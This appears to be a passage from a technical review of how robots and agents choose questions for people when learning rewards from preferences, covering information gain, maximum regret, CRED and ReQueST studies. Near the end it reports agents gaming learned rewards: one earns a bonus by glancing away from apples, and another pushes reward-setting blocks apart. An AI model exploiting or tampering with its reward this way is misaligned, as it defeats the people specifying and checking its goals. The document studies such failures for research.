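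The 2020 study by Bıyık and colleagues did include random questions. Instead of a linear reward, it used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can represent curved relationships. Ten people taught a Fetch robot to play mini-golf with eight targets, answering 15 questions for each of three methods. They also answered five random test questions. The Gaussian process predicted 74% of the test answers when it learned from questions chosen by information gain, compared with 62% when it learned from random questions. A linear reward learned from questions chosen by information gain also predicted 62%.

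Participants rated the final shots 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process with information gain, 5.1 with random questions and 3.4 for the linear reward. The linear model explored only shots near the limits of speed and angle, because a linear reward is always highest at an extreme. Some of these shots missed the target area. Choosing questions by information gain therefore doesn't help much if the reward model cannot represent what people want. The study did not measure how easy the questions were.

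### What answering costs a person

A labeller's burden includes the number of questions, the time and difficulty of each one, the wait between them, and the errors that hard or tiring questions cause. Reducing one can increase another. For example, asking questions in batches shortens the wait but requires more questions.

To limit the number of questions, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its cost. If the cost were 0.2 bits, the program would ask about the synthesised driving pair from the earlier example, worth 0.47 bits, but not the logged pair, worth 0.13. They prove that this stopping rule is optimal under their model, because a question is expected to provide less information once the user has answered others. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. In the experiments,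 the researchers tuned the cost using simulated users.

The cost can also depend on the question. One version favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, such as two clips with nearly the same speed and route but different distances to an obstacle. Such comparisons may be easier to interpret, but this cost was tested only in simulation.

The time per question depends partly on how much a person has to look at. *Beyond Labels* (2026) found that response times for questions about sets of words depended on the size of the set. Questions from later in the learning process, which the study treated as harder, took no longer after accounting for set size (p = 0.90). However, the stage of learning is only a rough indicator of difficulty, and reading words is quite unlike watching robot motion. For trajectories, clip length sets a minimum viewing time even when the choice is obvious.

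Showing more clips at once can make better use of that time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which ten experts used an interface for comparing groups of robot behaviours, in sessions of about two hours. They rated it as more efficient and useful than pairwise comparison. The study also counted mistakes against a known reward, but the sample was too small to establish a statistically significant difference.

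A question that someone answers quickly but wrongly can be worse for learning than one they skip. With the clear pair above, one mistaken answer raises the wrong reward's probability from 50% to 90%. It then takes a correct answer to a similar question to bring that probability back to 50%.

### When a large reward difference is still hard to judge

In all the simulations above, a question is hard only if the reward difference is small. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) extends this assumption to response times. In its model, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option at a rate equal to the reward difference, and answers when the evidence reaches a threshold. With the paper's thresholds, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact probability of each choice, and the expected response time for a reward difference of 4 is about half that for a difference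 of zero.

The model doesn't account for clips that take a long time to understand. If a car spins twice and comes to rest in the correct lane, the formula may give the clip a much lower reward than an ordinary lane change, but a viewer first has to work out what happened and whether the spin counts as a fault. Some response models allow for this by also treating very dissimilar items as hard to compare.

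In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 participants to compare trajectories of a robot arm carrying coffee over a table and a delivery robot moving through streets. One method built pairs from trajectories that were optimal under different plausible rewards, and also altered the environment. Another chose pairs of random rollouts from randomly altered environments. Both used information gain to select the final pair, but participants rated the first method's pairs easier to compare, with a median of 6.0 out of 7 versus 4.5, and reported less mental workload with them.

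Tung and colleagues found that people had more trouble interpreting the random rollouts, which did not have to reach the goal. This suggests that purposeful motion is easier to compare. But the random pairs may also have been closer in reward, because information gain doesn't guarantee the same reward difference in both sets of pairs. Ratings of the random pairs also varied widely, with the middle half spanning 3.75 points on the seven-point scale.

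People may also struggle because a pair differs in too many ways at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot tell people which features it was uncertain about and ask them to focus on those. In their user study, these explanations significantly improved the reward the robot learned. But part of the improvement may have come from how the robot interprets answers, because the method also assumes that people ignore every feature the explanation leaves out. If a person is asked to focus on distance but still reacts to speed, the robot will misinterpret the answer.

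Even a question that is easy to answer can confuse people about what the robot already knows. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) observe that people often find informative questions arbitrary and misleading. For example, a robot may know where most of the dishes go and still show someone two clips that suggest it doesn't.

A direct test would show people pairs with the same reward difference, some with ordinary motion and some with strange motion, and compare the ease ratings and errors. Tung and colleagues told participants which preferences to apply, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the researchers could calculate the reward difference for every pair. They did not report how the ease ratings varied with that difference.

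## Queries built from trajectories that are optimal under a plausible reward

Selecting queries by information gain avoids near-identical clips but does not favour ordinary driving. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a pair selected this way in the driving simulator. In one clip, the labeller's car repeatedly crashes into the other vehicle. In the other, it leaves the road and backs up until it is level with its starting point. The answer would help show whether someone minds collisions more than leaving the road, but no sensible driver would do either.

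Their remedy was to show only trajectories that are optimal under some reward the labeller might hold. The program picks two such rewards, works out the best trajectory under each, and asks the labeller which trajectory they prefer.

### From two rewards to two trajectories

After each answer, the program draws a sample of weightings from the reward posterior. It then chooses the two weightings, ω₁ and ω₂, with the highest value of

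p(ω₁) p(ω₂) + μ ‖ω₁ − ω₂‖,

where p is the posterior density and ‖ω₁ − ω₂‖ is the distance between the weightings. The product favours plausible weightings, the distance favours different ones, and the number μ sets the balance. An optimiser then searches for the trajectory with the highest reward under each weighting. Since this search can stop at a local optimum, the program runs it from ten random starting points and keeps the best result.

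Suppose three sampled weightings have densities of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. The first two are 0.1 apart, and the first and third are 0.9 apart. With μ = 1, the close pair scores 3.7 and the distant pair 1.9, so the program would probably show two very similar clips. With μ = 500, the close pair scores 54 and the distant pair 451, so the program favors the distant pair. Even then, it rarely picks a weighting that contradicts earlier answers, because all the candidates come from the posterior.

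### Air taxis with no flight data

The method comes from aviation. Engineers test collision avoidance systems against encounter models, which generate typical aircraft movements. They built the model for manned aircraft from nine months of American radar data, with almost 400,000 encounters. No such data existed for air taxis, so *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) proposed asking experts which of two sets of simulated landings looked more realistic, which makes the reward a measure of realism.

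Each set came from a policy that was optimal for one sampled weighting, and both policies started from the same initial states. The experts' answers would set the weights of three penalties, for acceleration, for jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and for speed near the ground. The researchers fixed a landing reward of 10,000 so that every aircraft in a query would land and the experts would not have to judge whether it should. They also had to add a small penalty for flying backward, because in early tests the aircraft slowed so much that it began to reverse. An optimal trajectory can therefore look absurd if the reward leaves out something that every pilot takes for granted.

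In the reported experiments, a simulated user rather than an expert answered the queries according to one hidden reward, and the program came close to that reward after about 40 queries. Each query took less than 15 seconds to compute, so the researchers estimated that a session would take an expert about 15 minutes. Learning was poor for small μ and stopped improving at around μ = 500. The program still learned well when the simulated user gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, learned more slowly at 20%, and no longer approached the true reward at 30%. The error and μ curves are averages of only five trials.

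### Fifteen drivers and one who liked reversing

In the 2021 driving study, 15 licensed drivers each compared 100 optimised pairs and then a fixed test set of 75 pairs. The aim was to test whether a neural network could learn an extra feature from the answers. Adding this feature improved predictions on the test set for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. Katz and colleagues did not give anyone queries chosen in another way, so these gains do not show whether optimised pairs are better than random or information gain pairs.

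One driver chose many backward trajectories, and the best trajectory under that driver's learned weights began by reversing. Optimised queries had evidently not removed backward driving, even though the researchers allowed only weights that reward lane keeping, target speed, correct heading and distance from the other car. The choice of features may explain this. The heading feature measures which way the car faces, so a car that reverses while facing forward gets the maximum heading score. Only the speed feature penalises reversing, and some sampled weightings give speed very little weight.

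### What optimal trajectories leave out

The table shows three clips from the driving example, with progress in tens of metres and clearance in metres. It includes a brisk passenger, with weights (2, 1), alongside the hurried and cautious ones.

| Clip | Progress, clearance | Reward for hurried (3, 1) | Reward for brisk (2, 1) | Reward for cautious (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4, 0.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
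| Moderate | 2, 1.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Slow | 1, 4 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

A clip that is worse than another on both counts cannot be optimal for any positive weights, so the method never generates useless queries in which everyone prefers the same clip for the same reasons.

It also never shows the moderate clip. The moderate clip beats the fast clip only if the weight on clearance is more than twice the weight on progress, and it beats the slow clip only if the weight on progress is more than 2.5 times the weight on clearance. No weighting satisfies both. This does no harm if the linear reward is correct. But someone who insists on 1.5 metres of clearance and beyond that cares only about progress would like the moderate clip best but would never see it.

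At first, the posterior also contains odd rewards, whose optimal trajectories are odd too. Restricting the signs of the weights helps, as does starting from other evidence. Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations and keep what they show about the features the person handled well. They make the belief flat for features the person neglected and pull the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. In simulation, when there were few queries, this method learned the reward up to 30.8% better than the standard starting belief did. However, under a flat belief, a reward for moving close to a person is as likely as a penalty for it. Their program selected queries from a bank of ready-made trajectories. If it had optimised trajectories for samples from this belief, some would have headed straight for the person.

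As the posterior narrows, the odd clips disappear, and almost no examples of bad driving remain. Answers about sensible trajectories can still determine the weights of a linear reward, but a neural network has to extrapolate to crashes that rarely or never appear in its training comparisons. In the 2021 study, the learned feature plotted for one driver was lower near the other car and outside the lanes, so a network can learn some of what makes driving bad. The plots don't show whether the values would stay accurate when an optimiser searches for high rewards.

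### Questions that would change what the robot does

Distance between weightings is a crude guide to which questions matter. The hurried and brisk passengers have different weights, but both want the fast clip, so a program that cannot tell them apart will still drive correctly. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, built a score around this fact. Regret is the loss that a person suffers if the robot optimises the wrong weights. Write P₁ for the best trajectory under ω₁ and P₂ for the best under ω₂. In the driving tasks, the regret of showing P₁ to someone with weights ω₂ is

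r(ω₁, ω₂) = 1 − (reward of P₁ under ω₂) / (reward of P₂ under ω₂).

The program asks about the pair P₁, P₂ that maximises

p(ω₁) p(ω₂) [r(ω₁, ω₂) + r(ω₂, ω₁)].

In the table, a hurried passenger who gets the slow clip loses 44% of the best possible reward, and a cautious passenger who gets the fast clip loses 58%, for a total regret of 1.02. The regret is 0.87 for the brisk and cautious passengers and zero for the hurried and brisk ones. If the three passengers are equally likely, the program compares the fast and slow clips. A high regret also means that the two clips differ widely in reward for both passengers, which should make the question easy to answer.

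A weakness of the ratio is that it changes when a constant is added to every reward, even though this doesn't affect anyone's choices. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used the difference in reward instead.

The 2020 experiments compared maximum regret with information gain over ten queries, with 200 simulated users per task. The maximum regret method chose its queries from the best trajectories for 200 random weightings. In the standard driving task, both methods led to equally good driving, although information gain recovered the weights more accurately. With additional driving features, maximum regret left almost no loss in most trials after eight queries, while information gain stalled at a median loss of about 5%. In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that users wanted it to seek or avoid. Maximum regret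 found the best route in nearly all trials after five queries, while information gain still had an average loss of about 15% after eight.

The simulated users also answered the regret queries correctly more often, 94% of the time against 84% in the standard driving task and 96% against 92% in the extended one. Because these users follow the logistic model, the result confirms that the reward differences were larger, but it doesn't show that people would find the clips easier to compare. Wilde and colleagues called for a user study to test this.

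In the two driving tasks, giving information gain the same optimal trajectories made no difference, which suggests that the improvement came from the regret score rather than the trajectories. In the robot task, information gain did very badly with random paths, so the researchers gave it the optimal ones for the reported comparison. The 2021 simulations are less favourable to regret. All methods chose from 200 optimal driving trajectories, and simulated users could answer "About Equal". After 20 queries, maximum regret and information gain both reached 97% of the best possible reward, and random selection reached 94%. Even a random pair is fairly useful when every trajectory in the pool is optimal under some plausible reward. The two user studies in that paper tested only information gain and random selection, so maximum regret had still not been tested with people.

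### Learning only as much as the task requires

Maximum regret needs an optimiser that can find the best trajectory for any reward, and it assumes that only the best trajectory matters. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) removes both conditions. The designer supplies a function f(ω, ω′) that measures how well two rewards agree for the purpose at hand. The program then selects the query whose answer is expected to make two rewards drawn at random from the posterior agree as closely as possible.

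Suppose the hurried, brisk and cautious passengers are equally likely and never make mistakes. A question that singles out the cautious passenger and one that singles out the brisk passenger each provide 0.92 bits. Let f be 0 if two passengers want the same clip and −1 if they don't. Before any question, the average agreement between two draws is −0.44. The question about the cautious passenger raises it to 0, whatever the answer. The question about the brisk passenger raises it only to −0.33 on average, because two times out of three the hurried and cautious passengers, who want different clips, are both still possible.

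The result depends on what the reward is used for. If it had to rank all three clips, the hurried and brisk passengers would no longer count as equivalent, because one ranks the moderate clip second and the other ranks it last. Information gain is the special case in which f rewards certainty about the weights themselves.

The function f can also use trajectories from a different source than the queries. For example, people might compare clips in a simulator while the program scores each question by how much it would improve predictions about real robot motion. Realism then matters less in the queries, as long as the trajectories used in f are realistic and the same reward applies in both settings. Ellis and colleagues tested such transfers in three settings: artificial trajectories with 15 features, a feeding task in which a reward learned with one robot arm had to work for another, and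 Reddit comments, where preferences about veterinary posts had to carry over to philosophy. Their method outperformed information gain by up to 85% on the agreement measures. Simulated users gave all the answers, about 95% of them correct, and the researchers did not compare the method with maximum regret.

### Changing the surroundings as well

All these programs search for trajectories in a fixed environment. If a short paved street leads straight to the customer, every plausible reward may favour it, and then no pair of optimal routes will show how someone feels about routes over grass. CRED, which Tung and colleagues tested with a coffee-carrying arm and a delivery robot, therefore changes the environment too.

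For a given environment, the method samples weightings from the posterior and keeps a subset that point in very different directions. It computes the best trajectory for each and scores every pair by information gain. The researchers call this counterfactual reasoning, because each trajectory shows what the robot would do if the corresponding reward were the true one. Unlike the 2021 driving method, it bases the final choice on the trajectories, so two different rewards with the same best route don't produce a query.

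An outer search then varies the environment. Testing each environment requires computing a new set of trajectories, so the program can't try many. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far to predict the information gain in untested environments and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tests the environment where the predicted gain plus a multiple of the uncertainty is highest. After a fixed number of rounds, the labeller sees the best pair found, in the environment that produced it.

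With ten simulated users, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in the tabletop task and 0.906 in street navigation. One baseline used information gain to choose among random rollouts. The other ran a policy trained on the average of the posterior, with 25% random actions, and levelled off at around 0.6. Removing either the counterfactual trajectories or the environment search lowered the accuracy or slowed learning in every task. Choosing environments at random also did worse, except that random rollouts in random street environments were competitive in navigation. These rollouts did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features.

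The study with 25 people compared three methods, with six queries per method in each task. The figures are medians.

| | CRED | Random rollouts in random environments | Average-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the assigned reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the assigned reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

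The accuracy differences were significant except between CRED and random rollouts in the tabletop task. In navigation, the researchers told people to avoid asphalt and mentioned that grass might use more energy, but set the true penalty for grass at twice the penalty for path length. Participants couldn't know that ratio, which may explain some of the lower correlations. The researchers didn't test people on counterfactual trajectories without environment design or with random environments, so the study can't separate the effect of sensible routes from that of well-chosen environments.

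### Optimal routes through impossible streets

Environment design can bring back the problem of realism by producing unlikely environments. The search maximises information gain over environments, much as the 2017 driving program maximised volume removal over steering and acceleration, and the score does not penalise an unlikely street or table. Only the limits on the environment's parameters can rule these out, and how well they do so varies by task. Wind strength in Lunar Lander stays within a set range. In the tabletop task, objects such as headphones and a piggy bank can plausibly sit side by side. A neural network also compresses the tabletop layouts into 20 numbers and turns any 20 numbers back into a layout, which should keep the results similar to the layouts it was trained on.

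An earlier version of the method uses a stranger street network, one that may be physically impossible. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) lets the program set the length, travel time and height change of each of 12 streets between nine junctions. The streets form loops, and on a real map the climbs and descents around a loop must cancel out. Because the program sets each street separately, nothing enforces this, and a loop could be uphill all the way. Each route would still be optimal for some plausible reward, even if the network could not exist.

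This doesn't matter for a simulated user with a linear reward, because a metre of climbing has the same weight in any town. The rewards learned on these artificial networks transferred to real street maps, where the resulting routes fell 0.01% short of the best possible reward on average. Random rollouts did nearly as well, with a shortfall of 0.33%. Adding environment design to the average-reward policy increased its shortfall from 0.6% to 3.5%, though results varied widely between runs. Tung and colleagues state that the method assumes the true reward is the same in every environment.

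People may not meet that condition. Someone might send a delivery robot across the grass in a park but not across a neighbour's lawn, and if the feature is just "grass", the program will treat an answer about one as applying to the other. In the 2026 navigation task, the program kept a real street layout and changed only the surfaces along the shortest path, which is safer, although it can still put grass where a real town is unlikely to have it. A stricter version could search only recorded maps and compute optimal routes through them. Its queries would probably be less informative, since random environments mostly did worse than designed ones in simulation, but the labeller would be judging places where a robot might actually go.

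## Imagined behaviour from a learned model in the ReQueST experiments

All the driving and delivery programs described above compute trajectories with a simulator that an engineer built. Many tasks have no such simulator, so a program that constructs clips for them must first learn a model of the environment from recordings. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained such a model and searched it for behaviour to ask about. They named the method ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization.

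In ReQueST, the labeller judges one transition at a time (a state, an action and the next state) as good, neutral or unsafe, instead of making comparisons. Each class has a fixed reward. In Car Racing, a simple video game viewed from above, driving onto a new patch of road is good (10), staying on a patch already visited is neutral (0), and leaving the road is unsafe (−1). Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons could replace these labels. In their experiments, simulated users provided all the labels.

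### From recordings to constructed clips

The program first collects trajectories, usually by acting at random, and trains a dynamics model on them. When the states are images, it also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (32 for Car Racing) and can rebuild the image from them. The program then repeatedly constructs clips, collects labels and retrains the reward model. The reward model is an ensemble that averages the predictions of four neural networks.

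Once the labeller is satisfied, an agent plans with the dynamics and reward models. It looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward over a fixed number of steps, takes the first action and plans again. This is called model predictive control.

The ideal query would be the one whose answer improves the final agent the most, but calculating this is impractical. ReQueST uses four simpler acquisition functions instead, and constructs a separate clip for each one in every round:

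- Uncertainty favours transitions on which the four networks disagree.
- High predicted reward brings up the behaviour that the reward model rates best. If that behaviour is in fact poor, the labeller's answer corrects the model before an agent can exploit the mistake, a problem known as reward hacking.
- Low predicted reward brings up the behaviour that the model rates worst, which adds examples of danger that are rare in ordinary recordings.
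- Novelty favours states far from those that already have labels. It helps most at the start, when the networks have had too few labels for their disagreement to mean much.

The uncertainty score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each network's prediction lies from the average of all four. This makes the score equal to the information gain formula given earlier, with the four networks in place of the reward posterior.

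### What λ controls

Without a constraint, these searches would drift towards extreme clips, much as the information gain of the synthesised driving pair kept rising as its differences grew. ReQueST therefore penalises unlikely trajectories. It constructs the clip τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is one of the four acquisition functions, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model, and λ sets how much that probability counts. The log probability adds up one term for the starting state and one for each step:

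log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Suppose clip A has J = 0.5 and log p = −20, while clip B has J = 0.9 and log p = −80. With λ = 0 the program picks B. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so it picks A. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.007. That value applies only to this example, because log p grows with the length of the clip while the uncertainty score is an average over its steps. Users have to find a suitable λ by trial.

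The formula contains no term for the probability of the actions. A clip in which the driver steers straight off the road can therefore score as well on p(τ) as one in which he follows the bend, provided the later images show what those controls would do. A high λ favours clips in which the environment responds realistically, even if no real driver would take those actions.

With λ = 0, the optimiser chooses every state freely, so a car can jump from one place to another. It still works on compressed versions of the images, which keeps the pictures somewhat similar to the recorded ones. The label "λ = ∞" refers to a different search, in which the optimiser chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model predicts the later states. The resulting clips are as faithful to the environment as the dynamics model is accurate. The label isn't literal, since with an infinite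 weight J would have no effect and the search would return the likeliest clip.

### Three tasks with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and Car Racing, with three random seeds each. In the digit task, the program constructs an image and the simulated user names the digit, with no sequence of actions.

| | Digits | Navigation | Car Racing |
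|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Digits 5 to 9 | Start in the lower left corner, near the goal | Normal game |
| Test conditions | Digits 0 to 4 | Start in the upper right corner, near a trap | Normal game |
| Model used to construct queries | Trained on all ten digits | Written by hand | Trained on random driving |
| Best λ | Intermediate | 0 | ∞ |

The experiments compared ReQueST with two baselines that took their queries from real behaviour in the training environment. One baseline ran an agent that optimised the current reward model, and the other acted at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as theirs. In navigation, its reward model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, while the baselines' reward models recognised no unsafe states and their agents failed 75% of the time.

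The navigation task also shows how reward-maximising queries can catch an error in the reward model without an agent having to act on it. The program started with a few demonstrations that led up and to the right, from the starting corner to the goal. The early reward model extrapolated that going further in the same direction would earn even more reward, so the first reward-maximising queries landed in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and after a few more queries the reward-maximising queries clustered inside the goal.

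The importance of the four acquisition functions varied by task. Removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance in the digit and navigation tasks. In Car Racing, removing the reward-minimising queries hurt performance most. Those queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could, which a normal drive rarely includes. Novelty queries helped at first in the digit task but later hindered learning, because images that were far apart in the compressed representation often looked like the same digit.

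### How the set-up shaped the results

Some of these results were almost certain in advance, because Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should do best and λ = ∞ should fail. Each query was a single step from the starting corner. With λ = 0, that step could end anywhere on the map, even in the opposite corner, which is about 140 times as far as the agent can move in one step. A step that obeyed the speed limit could not leave the starting corner, so it could not reach the trap. The jump made no difference to the simulated user, which only checked whether the end point lay in the goal or the trap. A person watching a video of it would have seen the agent vanish and reappear on the other side of the map.

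In the digit task, the baseline could request labels only for the digits 5 to 9 but was tested on 0 to 4, so it had no way to learn the labels it was tested on. ReQueST could request labels for all ten digits because the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten, which they say simplified the experiment. A generator trained only on 5 to 9 would have had to invent the other digits. The most uncertain images looked ambiguous but coherent, unlike the blends that Baum and Lang's labellers could not identify in 1992. However, a classifier trained on all the labelled digits supplied the answers, so the experiment does not show whether people could have read the images.

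When the researchers instead tested the digit and navigation reward models in the training conditions, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse. If an agent will face only situations found in its training environment, labels on real trajectories from that environment are at least as useful as labels on synthetic queries.

Car Racing is the most informative of the three tasks because it is the only one in which training and test conditions were the same, and ReQueST still beat both baselines. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the baselines' queries, which lacked variety and seldom showed the car off the road. A person could also fix that by recording some bad driving on purpose, but the experiment did not include this.

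Another baseline drew from the generative model at random, without optimising anything, which separates the effect of the search from that of the model. ReQueST did significantly better than this baseline in Car Racing and learned faster in the other two tasks. So the acquisition functions contribute something, although random positions on the map were eventually enough to find the trap.

Car Racing also needed more realism than the formula could provide, and the first clips were incomprehensible even with a high λ. The researchers therefore started each clip from a real recorded image and limited the optimiser's control over later states. The dynamics model predicts a weighted mixture of five possible outcomes for each step, and the optimiser could change only the weights, at a penalty. The best results still came from λ = ∞. Car Racing was the only task with both images and a learned dynamics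 model, and its most useful synthetic queries began with a real image and followed the predicted motion throughout.

### Learning about danger without visiting it

An agent that learns by trial and error has to fall into a trap before it can learn to avoid traps. ReQueST only needs a person to label an imagined fall. In the navigation task, it learned about the trap before the agent had taken a step. But the dynamics in that task were written by hand, so the result is weak evidence about agents that must learn how their environment behaves.

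When the dynamics model is learned, the danger shifts to collecting the recordings used to train it. The Car Racing model learned from random driving, in which the car can leave the road. Reddy and colleagues respond that the same model can be used for any number of later tasks, so any accidents during recording need not be repeated for each one. They also suggest training on safe demonstrations and on examples of past failures. With only safe recordings, the model must predict crashes without any data on them.

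In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this with an agent that collects apples in a three-dimensional arena seen in first person. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. One version of the arena ends in a cliff. The other contains two red blocks, and the distance between them sets the agent's reward, so touching them amounts to tampering with that reward.

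The people who made the recordings were told to explore thoroughly without falling or touching the blocks. They made some mistakes, so the researchers also trained a second version without any recording that contained an unsafe state. For this version, the researchers rebuilt the dynamics model, collected new ratings and trained a new reward model. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original.

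The likely reason is that the labellers gave the lowest rating to getting too close to an edge or a block, not just to falling off the edge or touching the block. Safe recordings contain many near misses, so the model can generate them. This works only where the danger has a visible boundary. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the only difference between safe and unsafe is whether the gripper opens. They suggest that recordings of plastic cups might help in such cases.

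The safety of the finished agent also depends on the checks someone can make before releasing it. A person could in principle watch it act inside the dynamics model, but the researchers judged their model too inaccurate for that. They also found that the reward model's error on held-out ratings poorly predicted the agent's performance. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena, which they acknowledge nobody could do in a task where accidents matter.

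### People rating generated video

The 2022 study was also the first test of ReQueST in which people did the labelling. Twenty paid contractors explored the arena for eight hours each and produced 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds. Contractors then rated 700 generated clips of 50 steps each by drawing a curve under the video with a mouse. The height of this curve, called a reward sketch, showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. The guidelines asked contractors to base the height on the distance from the nearest visible apple. The first 500 clips were generated from random actions. For the other 200, the program optimised the actions for the highest predicted reward in half the clips and the lowest in the other half.

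Rating the clips took about ten hours in all, an average of 51 seconds per clip, although the paper also gives a figure of 90 seconds. Collecting the recordings needed to generate the clips took 160 hours, about 16 times as long. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness from delays in the interface.

The video measured 96 by 72 pixels and often had visible errors. Apples flickered in and out of existence as the agent moved, and in long clips the whole scene could turn into a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to give a rating of zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. A clear view of a blank wall was also rated zero, so the reward model could not distinguish a dull scene from one that the labeller could not make out. Its predictions also fluctuated as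 apples appeared and disappeared.

The agent still learned the task reasonably well. In the cliff version it ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors during exploration. In the version with the blocks, only ReQueST could do the task. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples.

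The type of label made a large difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the good, neutral and unsafe labels from 2019, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the label "good" was rarely used, whereas a sketch gives some information whenever an apple is in view.

Because sketches reward being near an apple, the best strategy would be to walk up to one and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus, given when the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then dropped sharply, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. But the agent also learned to get the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and then looking back.

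Reward-maximising queries are meant to expose this kind of trick, but they could not do so here because they only reveal flaws in the reward they maximise. The program optimised the clips for the learned reward alone, while the agent planned with the learned reward plus the bonus.

The study shows that people can rate imperfect generated video well enough to train an agent. However, the researchers did not train a comparison agent on 200 more random clips instead of the 200 optimised ones, so the study does not show that the optimised clips were worth constructing. In a test with different fractions of the sketches, performance levelled off at roughly 250 sketches, but each fraction mixed random and optimised clips, so this test does not separate their effects either.

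### Two comparisons with other ways of asking

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) compares ReQueST with a method that constructs queries to test specific hypotheses. The method has to infer what a person cared about from one demonstration of them arranging objects. If a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, the person may have wanted it between them, or only close to the circle.

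The program, GEM, represents the goal as a graph that links the pairs of objects whose relation matters. To test whether a link is needed, it removes the link and searches for an arrangement that scores highly under the new reward and poorly under the old one. A person then judges whether that arrangement is acceptable. GEM can also test whether a relation still holds when a pair of objects is rotated or moved further apart. If so, one accepted arrangement represents all those produced by that change, and the program can train on the others without having them judged.

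With a simulated user, GEM learned goals that carried over to new layouts in eight tasks. ReQueST did not, even though the researchers gave ReQueST the same graph-based reward and the same demonstration. Three people answered 30 questions for each method in a ninth task, and GEM again did significantly better. Both methods construct their queries, so the comparison is not evidence against synthesis. It suggests that a general score such as uncertainty is a poor way to choose queries when the programmer knows what form the answer is likely to take. A version of GEM with random queries also failed.

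Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested ReQueST's search more directly in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They trained a dynamics model for Car Racing and had a person drive inside it with the arrow keys, on and off the road, which produced imagined clips with human-chosen actions. The labeller then classified both these clips and clips that ReQueST had optimised as good, neutral or unsafe.

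| | Optimised clips (ReQueST) | Clips driven by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the clips | About 242 minutes of computing | About 5 minutes of driving |
| Labels for the best model | 3,675 | 2,205 |
| Time spent labelling | About 102 minutes | About 61 minutes |
| Diversity score | 14.4 | 25.6 |

The agent trained on the driven clips also scored higher in the game, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06 in a one-sided test), and both agents left the road about equally often. The repeated trials used one labeller's answers, so they do not show how much the result would vary between labellers. The saving in time is much clearer, because ReQueST needed more than three minutes to construct a 50-step clip, and the labeller had to wait because each round depended on the answers to the previous one.

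The driven clips also covered more varied situations. ReQueST reached a few regions that the driver had missed, and Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a round or two of optimised queries at the end to fill such gaps. But driving inside the model requires a task that someone can perform with a keyboard or joystick. A robot arm with many joints is hard to control this way, and comparisons were attractive in the first place because they avoid such difficult demonstrations.

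### What labellers made of imagined driving

Kazantzidis and colleagues also used the driven clips for comparisons. A comparison took about 7 seconds and a label about 1.7, but agents trained on 20 minutes of comparisons were considerably better than those trained on 20 minutes of labels. Plain comparisons did not make the driving noticeably safer. In another version, the labeller said whether each clip was safe and stated a preference only if both were. This took less than a second longer per question, and the agent left the road significantly less often than with plain comparisons (p = 0.004) but was somewhat slower.

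The researchers insisted on human labellers because the game's own reward function depends on the car's true position, and a car in an imagined image has none. They say the simulated user in the 2019 Car Racing experiment was itself a reward model trained on real drives. Such a model returns an answer for any image, however garbled, so the 2019 results could not show how many clips a person would have found unreadable.

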